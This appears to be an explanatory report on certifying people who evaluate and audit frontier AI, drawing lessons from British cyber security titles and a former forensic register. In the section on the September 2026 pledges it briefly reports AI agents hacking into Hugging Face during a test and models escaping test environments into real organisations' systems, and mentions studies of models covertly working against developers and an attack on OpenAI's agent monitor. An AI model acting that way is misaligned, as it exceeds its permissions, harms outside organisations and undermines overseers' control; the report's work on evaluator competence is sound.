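# Peer-assessed professional certification for people who evaluate AI systems

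## What it means to certify a person who evaluates AI systems

Professional certification is a formal statement that a person has met a published standard of competence. Welders, financial planners and information-security managers can earn such certificates. The body that issues a certificate may set an examination, check the candidate's qualifications and years of experience, or ask people who already do the job to review the candidate's work. The last method, called peer assessment, usually involves a portfolio and an interview.

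People who test and audit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the companies that build them) have no settled way of showing that they are competent. Developers that want outsiders to examine their systems, regulators that must accept or reject the resulting reports, and insurers that must price the developers' risks all need skilled examiners, but mostly cannot judge that skill themselves. Developers can partly judge it because they employ people who run similar tests, but they also have a reason to prefer a lenient examiner. Outsiders cannot simply read the evidence themselves, either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. A certificate lets people who cannot judge an examiner rely on the judgment of someone who can.

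### Evaluators and auditors

An evaluator tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse the responses. Some tests measure ability in fields such as hacking or biology, where a capable system could help a criminal. Others check for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned.

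An auditor checks whether a developer's claim is true or whether the developer complies with a rule. In Brundage and colleagues' definition, frontier AI auditors are outsiders who get extensive but secure access to a developer's confidential information. They use it to check rigorously whether what the developer says about safety and security is true, and whether its systems and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. An evaluator would design and run a test, then report how much the model helped. An auditor would want to know whether the developer's own test used the version of the model that customers now have, whether the result supports so broad a claim, and who in the company could have overruled a bad result. The auditor may run tests too, but uses them to reach a conclusion about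 the developer.

In practice, the line between evaluating and auditing is blurry. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought was little evidence of the level of risk, given the survey's sample size, its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. This review looks much like auditing, but in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything.

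The blur between the two jobs matters for certification because they require different skills. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand model behaviour and attack scenarios, from people in the assurance trade, who know how to examine governance and internal controls, and says that neither background qualifies a person for the whole job. This seems right, although Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and so stands to gain from stricter rules about who may provide it. The range of skills may be wider still. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* cites guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, under which a proper evaluation requires experts in fields from cybersecurity to mental health. A certificate would therefore have to name a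 specialism, a branch of practice with its own version of the standard, because one that read only "competent AI evaluator" would be close to useless.

### Certification, registration, accreditation and licensing

Certification attests to competence but is not required to do the work, so an uncertified project manager can still manage projects. A licence is legal permission that a person or organisation must have to do the work. A surgeon who operates without one commits an offence.

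Registration means entry on a list of practitioners. The keeper of the list may require proof of competence or only a form and a fee, so the word "registered" means little unless the reader knows the conditions of entry. California passed a law in 2026 that creates a registry of AI evaluators. These arrangements can also be combined. For example, a government can require a certificate for a licence, and a register can admit only certificate holders.

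In standards terminology, accreditation is recognition that an organisation is competent to test, inspect or certify. Some writers on AI use the term differently. Brundage and colleagues, for example, refer to accrediting auditors.

### The chain of trust and ISO/IEC 17024

A buyer who relies on a certificate must also trust the body that issued it, which may be careless or may certify anyone who pays. The usual remedy is for an accreditation body to check the certifying body, which in turn tests the person. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this in Britain, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board does similar work in the United States. Their staff and technical experts read a certifying body's procedures, visit its offices, watch its examinations and return at intervals. Accreditation bodies also inspect one another under international agreements, so the highest level of checking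 relies on peer review too.

ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard used to accredit bodies that certify people. It applies to occupations as different as welding inspection and security management, and it governs how a certifying body determines what candidates should know, without specifying that knowledge itself. The 2012 edition defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results. The body must analyse the tasks that make up the job, derive from them the competence a candidate needs, and choose assessment methods that are fair, valid and reliable. It must also set terms for renewing, suspending and withdrawing certificates, and hear appeals.

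Much of the rest concerns impartiality. The certifying body must identify threats to its impartiality, including those from its owners, funding sources and staff relationships, and show how it removes or reduces them. It must not require candidates to belong to an association, which is a problem for professional societies that prefer to certify their own members. The official who decides whether to grant a certificate must not have examined or trained the candidate.

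A body that sells courses profits when its students pass, and a teacher who examines a former pupil is also judging their own teaching. ISO/IEC 17024 allows one organisation to both train and certify, but treats the combination as a threat to impartiality and attaches conditions. The organisation must keep its certification work independent of its courses, must not suggest that buying its course helps a candidate pass, and may not require that course where an equivalent exists elsewhere. A trainer must also wait two years before examining someone they have taught, unless the body can show that a shorter gap would not harm impartiality. In a large occupation this only affects scheduling, but in one as small as frontier AI evaluation, the best available assessor may be the person who taught the candidate the job.

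An accreditation body can confirm that a certifying body follows a sound procedure, but the definition of good practice comes largely from practitioners. If the job analysis drew on a dozen people who shared a mistaken habit, every organisation in the chain could do its work properly and candidates would still be certified for having that habit.

### Three ways to test competence

ISO/IEC 17024 lets a certification body test candidates in writing, orally, by a practical task or by observation. The body might want to know, for example, whether a candidate could have written something like METR's review of Anthropic's risk report.

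In an examination, the certifying body could ask candidates why answers from a small survey mislead, or give them an invented risk report with planted errors and count how many they find. Every candidate faces the same task, and markers can apply one scheme. Supervision also confirms that the work is the candidate's own, which matters more now that AI systems can write a passable answer to most examination questions. The weakness is that the examiner has already done part of the evaluator's job by choosing the documents, narrowing the problem to fit a few hours and deciding on the right answer. In a real engagement, the evaluator has to work out what to ask for and stand by a finding while the developer's staff argue that it is wrong. Examination questions also become outdated quickly in this field.

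A record of qualifications and hours is the easiest evidence to check, usually with a phone call to an employer or university. It keeps out impostors and complete beginners. But it doesn't distinguish ten good evaluations from ten poor ones, and it wouldn't show whether METR's imaginary candidate had noticed the trouble with the survey. Requiring many hours of experience would also shut out nearly everyone in a young occupation, including the able newcomers from security research or biology whom it most needs.

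Peer assessment examines a candidate's work more directly than other methods do. Assessors can read the candidate's actual report, ask why one result deserved more weight than another, and find out what the candidate would have done with another month. An experienced reader may notice a missing test that a marking scheme would not list. A good review differs from a merely tidy one mostly in the evaluator's judgement under uncertainty, which seems hard to assess any other way.

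It can also go wrong in more ways. Candidates choose their own best work. Evaluation reports usually have several authors, so the interview has to establish who did what. Reuters, in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, reported on a contract whose terms can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such terms could easily keep the decisive evidence out of a portfolio, leaving the assessor to judge conclusions without seeing what supports them. Assessors may also be the candidate's friends or competitors. Even careful assessors can disagree, which makes the reliability that ISO/IEC 17024 requires harder to show than it is for a marked exam.

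Peers are also poor at spotting errors that the whole occupation makes. According to NPR, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, said it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, went further and said that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. If they are right, assessors can certify that a candidate follows the best current practice, but that practice may not be very good. Re-performance, in which a second team independently repeats the evaluation, would catch a wrong result behind a persuasive report, but it costs about as much as the original and would miss any errors that both teams made.

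So a sensible scheme would probably use the record as a condition of entry, an examination to test basic knowledge, and peers to assess the rest. Even together, these would not establish independence, because it depends on an evaluator's relationship with a particular developer and can change with the next contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence separately from expertise and includes the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A certificate can bind its holder to a code of conduct, but it cannot remove the worry about losing access.

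### The pledges of September 2026 and what followed

Who is fit to evaluate AI systems became a pressing question in September 2026. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got out of test environments and into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic then pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its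 four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The signatories did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method. Desai points out that they also did not define who qualifies to do the assessment or what independence requires.

Without such a definition, the developers have chosen their own examiners. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and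 Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant commercial ties to the developer.

METR followed on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, though they cannot see customer data or model architecture. Anthropic is also building three tiers of access, a kind of grading scheme for evaluators run by the company they evaluate. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began in the lowest tier, and Anthropic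 will consider widening its access and publication rights after its current review.

Evaluators have begun to publish work that could go in a portfolio. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It also released the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and found new vulnerabilities.

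On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which sounds closer to consulting than to auditing. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that in many cases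 OpenAI approves each member of the evaluation teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to discount its tone somewhat, but the approval detail matters for certification. If no outside body vouches for individual evaluators, a developer can present its veto over them as quality control, and outsiders cannot tell whether it is.

On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Business Standard reports that the companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices for their systems. But the accord contains no minimum qualifications for the auditors. If other industries are a guide,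 certification for those auditors will come late. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the British government's unit for AI assurance, interviewed experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety, medical devices and cybersecurity. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, because it needs settled standards and methods to certify against. CDEI still advised starting the discussion early, so that a scheme could develop alongside the standards.

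## Peer-assessed titles in British cyber security

Britain has spent about ten years building a certification scheme for cyber security professionals, and AI evaluation has no equivalent. The UK Cyber Security Council, a charity with a royal charter, keeps a national register of these professionals and awards titles to people whose competence other practitioners have assessed. According to the *Government statement on the adoption of UK Cyber Security Council standards*, employers struggled to tell whether they had the skills they needed, and practitioners found it just as hard to demonstrate their competence. Engineering and audit deal with this through standards and regulated titles, and the government wanted cyber security to do the same. Its reasons would apply to AI evaluation almost unchanged, and it has since looked to the Council as a model for AI assurance.

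### The standard and the four titles

The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard for Professional Competence & Commitment* defines competence as the ability to carry out cyber security activities successfully. Candidates must show it in five areas: knowledge, understanding and experience; communication; integrity; professional commitment; and leadership and mentoring. The definition includes knowing the limits of one's abilities and when to ask for help, a useful requirement for someone whose reports the client cannot check.

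The four titles differ in how broad and deep that competence must be. Associate is for people at the start of a career and has no specialism. The Council did not open it to general applicants until April 2026 (Salivio, 2026, *UK cyber council launches title for first-time entrants*). Candidates for the next three titles, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered, must choose a specialism. The requirements accumulate, so a Chartered candidate must also meet those of the three lower titles.

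The Council planned sixteen specialisms and has opened about half of them. Each has its own version of the standard, with examples of the evidence that assessors expect. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Standard of Professional Competence and Commitment* for security testing compares the two senior titles:

| | Principal | Chartered |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping a test | Can define the scope for a large or complex environment | Can do so for any engagement, including tests across several environments and technologies |
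| Keeping records | Keeps accurate records, including how to repeat a finding | Makes sure that the whole team's records are good |
| Understanding risk | Understands the business risk that a weakness creates | Also understands the risks of the testing itself |
| Presenting findings | To senior managers, such as the head of information security | To the board |

Holders of either title must be able to decide whether a finding is serious enough to tell the client at once or can wait until the end of the day or the final report. An evaluator who finds a way round a model's safeguards would face much the same decision.

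Assessors use these examples to guide their questions, not as a checklist. Candidates need thorough and detailed knowledge of at least 80% of the competences, and a lower but acceptable level in the rest. It isn't clear how to measure the 80% threshold when the competences include integrity.

### One candidate's route to the Chartered title

The Council leaves most assessment to licensed bodies, existing professional organisations that it authorises to judge candidates and recommend them for the register. One is the Chartered Institute of Information Security (CIISec). A security architect who applies to CIISec for the Chartered title, for example, follows the process described in full in its *Candidate Guidance UKCSC* (2025).

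The applicant must first be a full member of CIISec. That requirement would probably be an obstacle if the scheme sought accreditation under ISO/IEC 17024, which prohibits compulsory membership.

She then fills in a form and attaches a CV. For each competence she describes a separate piece of work in about half a page, covering the situation, her task, what she did and the result. CIISec tells candidates to write "I" rather than "we" and to avoid saying that a threat assessment "was produced", because the assessors need to know which part of a team's work each candidate did.

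Knowledge, understanding and experience carry 60% of the marks, and the other four areas share the rest. This weighting favours technical substance over polish, but does not settle whether strong technical marks can offset a weak answer on integrity. The Council's standard makes values and conduct mandatory, yet also allows a licensed body to pass a candidate who is weaker in one area.

Two referees who are familiar with the applicant's technical knowledge and work tell CIISec whether they support her application. They mainly guard against made-up claims, since a colleague would know if she had never led the project she describes. But she chooses the referees and is unlikely to pick people who are critical of her work.

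The documentary review comes next. CIISec's staff return incomplete forms, and then Council-approved assessors from her specialism read the evidence. They can ask for more evidence, suggest a lower title or a different specialism, or put her forward for interview. The review catches people who have misjudged their level before anyone spends time interviewing them.

The interview, which CIISec calls a professional discussion, lasts two hours for a Chartered candidate, 90 minutes for a Principal and an hour for a Practitioner. Two approved assessors conduct it, normally online. At least one must come from the candidate's specialism, and neither can come from her own organisation. They start from her written evidence but may go beyond it. Only at this stage can anyone find out whether she understands the decisions she claims as hers. Having two assessors gives some protection against one person's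 prejudice or poor judgement, and the rule about specialism stops two generalists from passing an architect just because she speaks well. The assessors can recommend the Chartered title, a lower one or none. They can recommend a different specialism only if one of them holds it.

CIISec's accreditation committee, whose members are also approved assessors, then reviews all the evidence and the earlier recommendations. It mainly keeps CIISec's assessors to the same standard, so that a candidate assessed by a lenient pair does not get a title that a stricter pair would have refused. The Council's own registration committee makes the final decision. This lets the Council check the licensed bodies' standards, which is necessary because candidates can choose where to apply and would otherwise have good reason to take their fees to the most lenient body.

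Nobody in this chain watches the candidate work or repeats any of her work. CIISec's guidance doesn't ask for finished reports or designs either, so the assessors rely on the form, the CV and what she tells them. This helps candidates whose work is confidential, many of whom would have nothing to put in a portfolio, because they can describe a job without handing over the client's documents. But a candidate who made a serious mistake without noticing it will describe the project as a success, and two strangers working from half a page have little chance of discovering the mistake.

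Under the fourth version of the standard, registrants must also revalidate their title every three years with an updated CV, evidence of professional development and references. Anyone who has not revalidated within a further year comes off the register. CIISec's *Chartering & Professional Registration* adds that registrants must submit evidence of professional development every year.

### How the scheme began

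The Council inherited a long practice of certifying consultants for government work. Around 2006, according to IAP, a British professional body for software developers, consultants on an approved government list began submitting dissertations based on their own work to qualify. Between about 2010 and 2012, CESG, then the government's authority on information security, devised the Certified Professional scheme (CCP). It recognised people in named roles, such as security architect, who had shown over time that they could apply their skills to real problems. CESG later became part of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). By 2021, the scheme was called Certified Cyber Professional and had a lower level, Associate, as well as full certification (NCSC, 2021).

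CCP first served the government's needs, and the idea of a body for the whole occupation came later. Warwick CIM's *Professionalisation and Inclusion* traces that idea to the National Cyber Security Strategy of 2016 and a public consultation in 2018. That body, the Council, became a company in 2020 and received its royal charter in 2022. It wrote the standard with help from more than 30 organisations that attended two workshops in London. It modelled the review process on the one engineering institutions already used, partly so that those institutions could adopt it with little disruption.

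The UK Cyber Security Council ran two pilots in the financial year 2022–23, one in governance and risk management and the other in secure system architecture and design. Its *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2023* (2023) records that the Council recruited volunteer assessors from the cyber security community. It is unclear how the Council chose among the volunteers, and no account of the selection turned up elsewhere. The Council defines an assessor as a professionally registered person whom it has approved and trained. There were no registrants when the pilots began, so the Council must have accepted the first assessors on some other basis.

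There are two hints about what that basis was. The UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) lists an "assessor route" among the main ways people had joined the register, which suggests that those who agreed to assess others got their own titles through a separate channel. The report doesn't explain what they had to prove. Some of the early volunteers also probably held CCP certificates, which would have given the Council an independent reason to trust them. But the formal plan to assess CCP holders and transfer them to the register dates only from 2023–24, when the Council took over the CCP scheme, so it cannot account for the pilots.

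That same year the Council issued its first two licences, to CIISec and to The Cyber Scheme, an examining body for penetration testers. A consultation on the specialisms and titles led the Council to add a fourth title, Practitioner, according to the UK Cyber Security Council's *Trustee Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2024* (2024). CREST, an international industry body, and ISC2, which issues one of the best-known security certificates, later became licensed bodies.

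### Security testing

Penetration testers break into their clients' systems, with permission, and report how they did it. Penetration testing is the Council specialism closest to adversarial testing of AI, and the one in which the scheme relies least on peers.

Practical examinations are the main test of a tester's technical ability. The Cyber Scheme sets one that combines hands-on tasks, technical questions and reporting, and candidates for the Practitioner title in security testing must pass it or an approved equivalent. CREST has its own examination for Practitioner candidates and harder ones for Principal and Chartered candidates, who choose between testing infrastructure and testing applications. The same pass counts towards either senior title, but Chartered candidates must also show that they have led a significant amount of testing. The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*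 suggests that team leaders with under three years' experience usually fit the Principal title and that those with more than five tend to fit Chartered.

The examination covers the first area of the standard. Candidates then give evidence on the other four, which include communication and integrity, in a written application. At The Cyber Scheme, they next have an interview with peers or provide a written attestation from someone else. The interviewers come largely from industry and hold the appropriate title in the specialism. When it received its licence in June 2024, CREST (2024) announced that it had piloted a method under which most security testing applicants no longer need an interview. Its application form instead includes a recommendation from the candidate's employer.

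There is a good case for using an examination to assess technical skill. An examiner learns more from watching a candidate attack a system than from a conversation, and relying on the examination saves the time of senior testers, who are in short supply. Relying on the employer's recommendation is harder to defend. An organisation that attests to a candidate's competence must have signed a code of conduct or ethics, but it may lose work if the candidate does not get the title. An independent interviewer has no such stake, and independence seems to matter most when assessing integrity.

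The examination result also expires. CREST says that holders must keep a valid technical certificate alongside the title and pass a recognised examination every three years. Security testers therefore have to prove their technical skill again, which they could not do with a CV and a list of training courses.

The employer's stake in these titles is clearest in CHECK, the scheme through which the NCSC approves companies to carry out penetration tests. CHECK used to accept examination passes alone, but in November 2024 the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) replaced them with the Council's titles. A team leader now needs at least the Principal title in security testing, and a team member needs the Practitioner title. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* lists deadlines of 31 March 2025 for existing leaders and 31 March 2026 for existing members. Those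 who missed the deadline could not work in the scheme until they obtained the title. Testers without a title can still work for other clients, so it isn't a legal licence, but it has the same effect for CHECK work.

The NCSC requires more than the title. Team leaders must also have security clearance, a record of satisfactory work with customers and a permanent job with only one CHECK company. The team as a whole must have the right mix of expertise for the technologies in the target system, which certificates for individuals do not ensure. The company must follow set methods for testing and reporting. If a customer asks for a test that would not reveal how vulnerable its system is, the company must explain this and propose an alternative. If the customer insists, the company must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report.

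CHECK also includes a review of finished work, which the title process lacks. Every CHECK company's contract with its customer must allow the company to send its report to the NCSC. In *What testers need to know about the changes to the CHECK scheme*, Cradduck (2025) tells fellow testers to expect frequent and detailed reviews of these reports. A scheme for AI evaluators could include the same clause. Developers would have to agree before the work began that a supervising body could read the report, but they would not have to publish anything confidential.

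Other government schemes use the titles to different degrees. NCSC's *Assured CIR updates* requires head consultants to hold the Chartered title in incident response to serve at the higher level of its scheme for companies that deal with cyber attacks. A role profile from UK Government Security sets the Chartered title in security testing as the accreditation level for a senior penetration-testing job. The rules are looser for people who assess companies under Cyber Essentials, the government-backed scheme for basic security. IASME (2026), which runs that scheme, accepts a Council title in any specialism, a CCP certificate or one of three commercial certificates, and some of these alternatives to the title involve no peer interview.

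### Uptake, cost and complaints

Vanessa Henneker, the Council's chief operating officer, says in *Tackling the Cyber Skills Gap* that the register reached 1,000 people by the end of 2025. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) puts the cyber security workforce at about 143,000, so fewer than one in a hundred had registered. The Council awarded over 150 titles in 2023–24 and added 386 people to the register in 2024–25. Its 2024–25 report does not break the register down by specialism or give a pass rate or the number of assessors, and no figures for these turned up elsewhere. Without a pass rate, it is hard to tell whether the assessments are demanding.

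The Council says that all but a few registrants so far came through the pilots, the assessor route or government-funded paths. In 2024–25 one government fund supported 110 people and NCSC sponsorship supported another 196. If all of them joined the register that year, public money helped about four in five of the new registrants. It is therefore hard to know how many practitioners value the title enough to pay for it themselves.

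The Cyber Scheme's *Professional Registration* lists a fee of £775 plus VAT, which includes the Council's own charges. Since an increase in May 2026, CREST has charged members £560 and non-members £800, also before VAT. In early 2026 CIISec was charging from £350 for Associate candidates to £700 for Principal or Chartered candidates. Security testers pay for the examination separately. CREST's certified-level examinations cost £1,600, so a non-member who starts without one would spend £2,400 before tax to become a Principal, and then pay for another examination three years later. As the CHECK deadlines approached, the Cyber Scheme estimated that applications would take about eight weeks and advised candidates to apply two or three months ahead.

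As early as 2023–24, the Council listed among its main risks that its pricing could keep people out and that some licensed bodies might refuse to accept it. It has responded by finding subsidies rather than cutting the price. This worked for CHECK team leaders, who had a deadline and a funded place, but it doesn't help a tester outside government work who wonders what the title would add to an examination pass that clients already recognise.

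That tester's doubt is the second common complaint, that the titles duplicate existing certificates. In New Business' *Cyber security management and education setting standards*, the Council conceded that in a market with dozens if not hundreds of courses, its titles could look like more "noise". It replied that a title recognises the knowledge and experience people already have instead of giving them another course to take. This is a fair answer for a security architect, whose judgement no multiple-choice examination would capture. It is less convincing for security testers, who must hold the old certificate and also pay for the title. The Council has tried to reduce the overlap by mapping existing certificates to its standard, so candidates can use them as evidence.

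The Council gives the frankest account of the low uptake. Its 2024–25 report says that the register grew more slowly than forecast and that a shortage of assessors limited how many candidates the licensed bodies could process. It also mentions concerns about the quality of the assessors and their assessments, but doesn't say what went wrong. These problems make each other worse. A small register yields few assessors, because assessors have to be registered professionals, and a body short of assessors will find it hard to drop the weak ones. The Council responded by reviewing quality across the scheme, writing a new framework for checking it, looking for more licensed bodies and assessing Associate candidates itself.

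The Council's finances may limit how much of this it can do. Its income in 2024–25 was about £1.5 million, of which £1.1 million came from a government grant. The grant will shrink over the following three years, and the Council's auditors noted a material uncertainty over whether its commercial income would grow enough for it to carry on. The Council therefore needs more registrants, which gives it an awkward incentive to approve candidates, since it makes the final decision on each one.

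The Council hopes that registration will eventually become compulsory for all cyber security professionals, and it is looking for legislation that would help. The Cyber Scheme made a milder proposal in a submission, published by the UK Parliament in January 2026, on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It suggested that regulators should consider whether a critical supplier's security staff hold the Council's titles or are working towards them, but it did not ask Parliament to make the titles mandatory. The Cyber Scheme sells assessments for those titles, so it would gain from the change.

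## The British register of forensic practitioners, 1999 to 2009

Britain previously had a voluntary, peer-assessed and government-subsidised register of forensic practitioners. The Council for the Registration of Forensic Practitioners (CRFP) ran it, listing people who gather or interpret evidence for the courts, from fingerprint examiners to toxicologists and forensic archaeologists. The government set up CRFP in 1999, and it stopped trading on 31 March 2009. Alan Kershaw, its first chief executive, explained its purpose to Scottish solicitors in *Supporting credentials* (Kershaw, 2005) by asking how a court that needs experts because it lacks their knowledge can decide who is an expert.

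### Why the government set it up and who ran it

A series of miscarriages of justice prompted the register. Kershaw names the Birmingham Six and the Guildford Four, who spent years in prison for IRA bombings before the courts quashed their convictions. In November 1997 a working group under Lord Lewis recommended an independent registration council. The Council for the Registration of Forensic Practitioners (CRFP) followed two years later as a private company with public funding. The Independent's *Cuts to forensic watchdog 'will cause miscarriages of justice'* also attributes the register to fears that bogus scientists were posing as expert witnesses.

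A register is much better at stopping bogus scientists than at preventing miscarriages of justice, because a well-qualified expert can also mislead a court. In *Certification, registration and assessment of digital forensic experts*, Sommer (2011) mentions trials in which mothers went to prison over the deaths of children after a paediatrician went beyond his expertise and misunderstood the statistics. Sommer is a digital forensics specialist who helped to run one part of the register. He also quotes its most persistent critic, Chris Pamplin, who argued that no accreditation scheme could stop a competent expert from making a mistake on a given day. Pamplin edited a rival directory of expert witnesses, but Kershaw conceded much the same point.

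In 2005 most members of the governing council were users of forensic evidence, including a judge, a chief constable and representatives of barristers and solicitors. CRFP (2008) listed a board of fifteen in a submission to the government's new Forensic Science Regulator. Five were lay members, five worked for police bodies, and practitioners had elected only two. CRFP kept apart from professional societies because those societies promote their members' interests. It was less clearly independent of the government. The Home Office paid its grant through the National Policing Improvement Agency, whose chief executive sat on CRFP's board, and CRFP worried about how this looked to the public.

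### How assessors examined casework

Applicants sent CRFP evidence of their qualifications and training, references, and a list of their recent reports. An assessor from the same specialty chose three or more of those reports for the applicant to supply, with names removed where necessary. This was stricter than the process for British cyber security titles, which requires no finished work. Applicants still drew up the list, but they could not count on the assessor picking their best report.

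The assessor then completed a form to confirm that the work met about ten criteria, which Sommer doesn't list. Practitioners who answered a government consultation in 2009 recalled that the assessment covered the work from the choice of procedure to the interpretation of the results. A lead assessor and separate scrutineers reviewed each judgement to prevent assessors from passing their friends, and the Lord Chancellor appointed verifiers to check the process. Kershaw wrote that the register gave no "grandparent" rights, which new registers usually grant so that established practitioners can join without assessment.

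The Forensic Science Regulator (2009) summarised the 53 responses to that consultation. Some respondents objected that an assessor who only reads documents cannot tell what the examiner missed in the physical examination. Others said that CRFP had caught applicants who had passed their employers' internal reviews while using incorrect methods or producing biased results. This is the best evidence that the assessments worked. However, CRFP's board was among the respondents and the summary doesn't attribute individual comments, so the claim may have come from CRFP itself. CRFP's submission reported that some serving police officers had failed.

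Registrants submitted an annual return and had to revalidate after four years. CRFP could investigate registrants who broke its code of conduct, and in August 2008 it had eight cases open. Its submission doesn't list the penalties. Even removal from the register could not have stopped anyone from testifying, because lawyers could still use unregistered experts. CRFP suspected that practitioners of borderline competence were deliberately staying off the register, where it could not discipline them.

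### Reach and income

The register had over 2,200 entries by October 2005. In a later letter to Times Higher Education, Michael Goldstein, CRFP's chairman, said it had more than 2,500 practitioners in 25 specialties. By August 2008 it had 2,730, well short of the 6,000 to 7,000 that Kershaw had expected eventually. CRFP reported that over 30 people joined each month, but the net increase since October 2005 averaged about 16 a month. Unless recruitment had only recently risen, roughly one person was leaving for every two who joined.

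About two thirds of the entries were for scene examination and fingerprint work, which the police mostly do in-house. Scene examination alone had over 1,200 registrants. Computing had 23, paediatrics five and podiatry four.

The Home Office had hoped that fees would eventually replace its grant. At £165 each, 2,730 registrants could have paid CRFP about £450,000 a year. That had to cover a chief executive and four staff, training for more than 250 assessors, disciplinary cases, and assessors' fees of £40 per application. Sommer says that a digital forensics assessment took around three hours, while defence experts could earn £100 an hour from legal aid work. If CRFP had paid its assessors that rate, one assessment would have cost £300, nearly twice the applicant's annual fee. Sommer concludes that, in general, more thorough assessments cost more and higher costs reduce the number of applicants.

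### Why forensic doctors stayed out

Forensic pathologists examine bodies after suspicious deaths, and forensic physicians mostly examine living victims and suspects. Both give evidence that can decide a case, so courts would especially want to check them. The pathologists did not join the register, and the specialty of medical examination had only 16 entries in August 2008. Kershaw (2007), in *Eight years on*, called forensic medical practitioners "difficult to regulate" and predicted that even the pathologists would eventually join.

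In their letter *Regulation of forensic physicians and the CRFP*, Wall and Norfolk (2007) wrote that the forensic physicians' association had piloted CRFP's assessment and found it "fundamentally flawed" because it failed to identify forensic competence. The association proposed an alternative based on appraisal, but CRFP rejected it and opened the specialty without the association's support. CRFP apparently believed that individual doctors were keen to register, but few did. Wall and Norfolk don't explain the flaw or how the pilot revealed it, so their criticism is hard to judge.

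The association also objected to the register's scope. CRFP wanted to register everyone who practised in the field, including doctors who didn't give expert opinions in court, and the association feared that lawyers would mistake registration for proof of expert status. Kershaw's complaint that too few users consulted the register before paying for an "expert" seems to support this concern.

Doctors also had less to gain from registration than most. The General Medical Council already regulated them, and from April 2006 forensic physicians had their own faculty within the Royal College of Physicians. The pathologists had their own register, which CRFP wanted to close. Both sides therefore had an institution to defend, and CRFP had no way to compel agreement.

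### Digital forensics

In digital forensics, where examiners recover and interpret data from computers and other devices, CRFP had no established regulator to compete with. Nobody had to join a professional body to practise. The British Computer Society had more than 70,000 members, but over a million people worked in British computing. The society had also worried about its liability if it recommended an expert who proved negligent. Training companies sold many "certified" courses in computer forensics. Sommer thought that some were good, but that a solicitor could not tell which, or whether anyone ever failed them.

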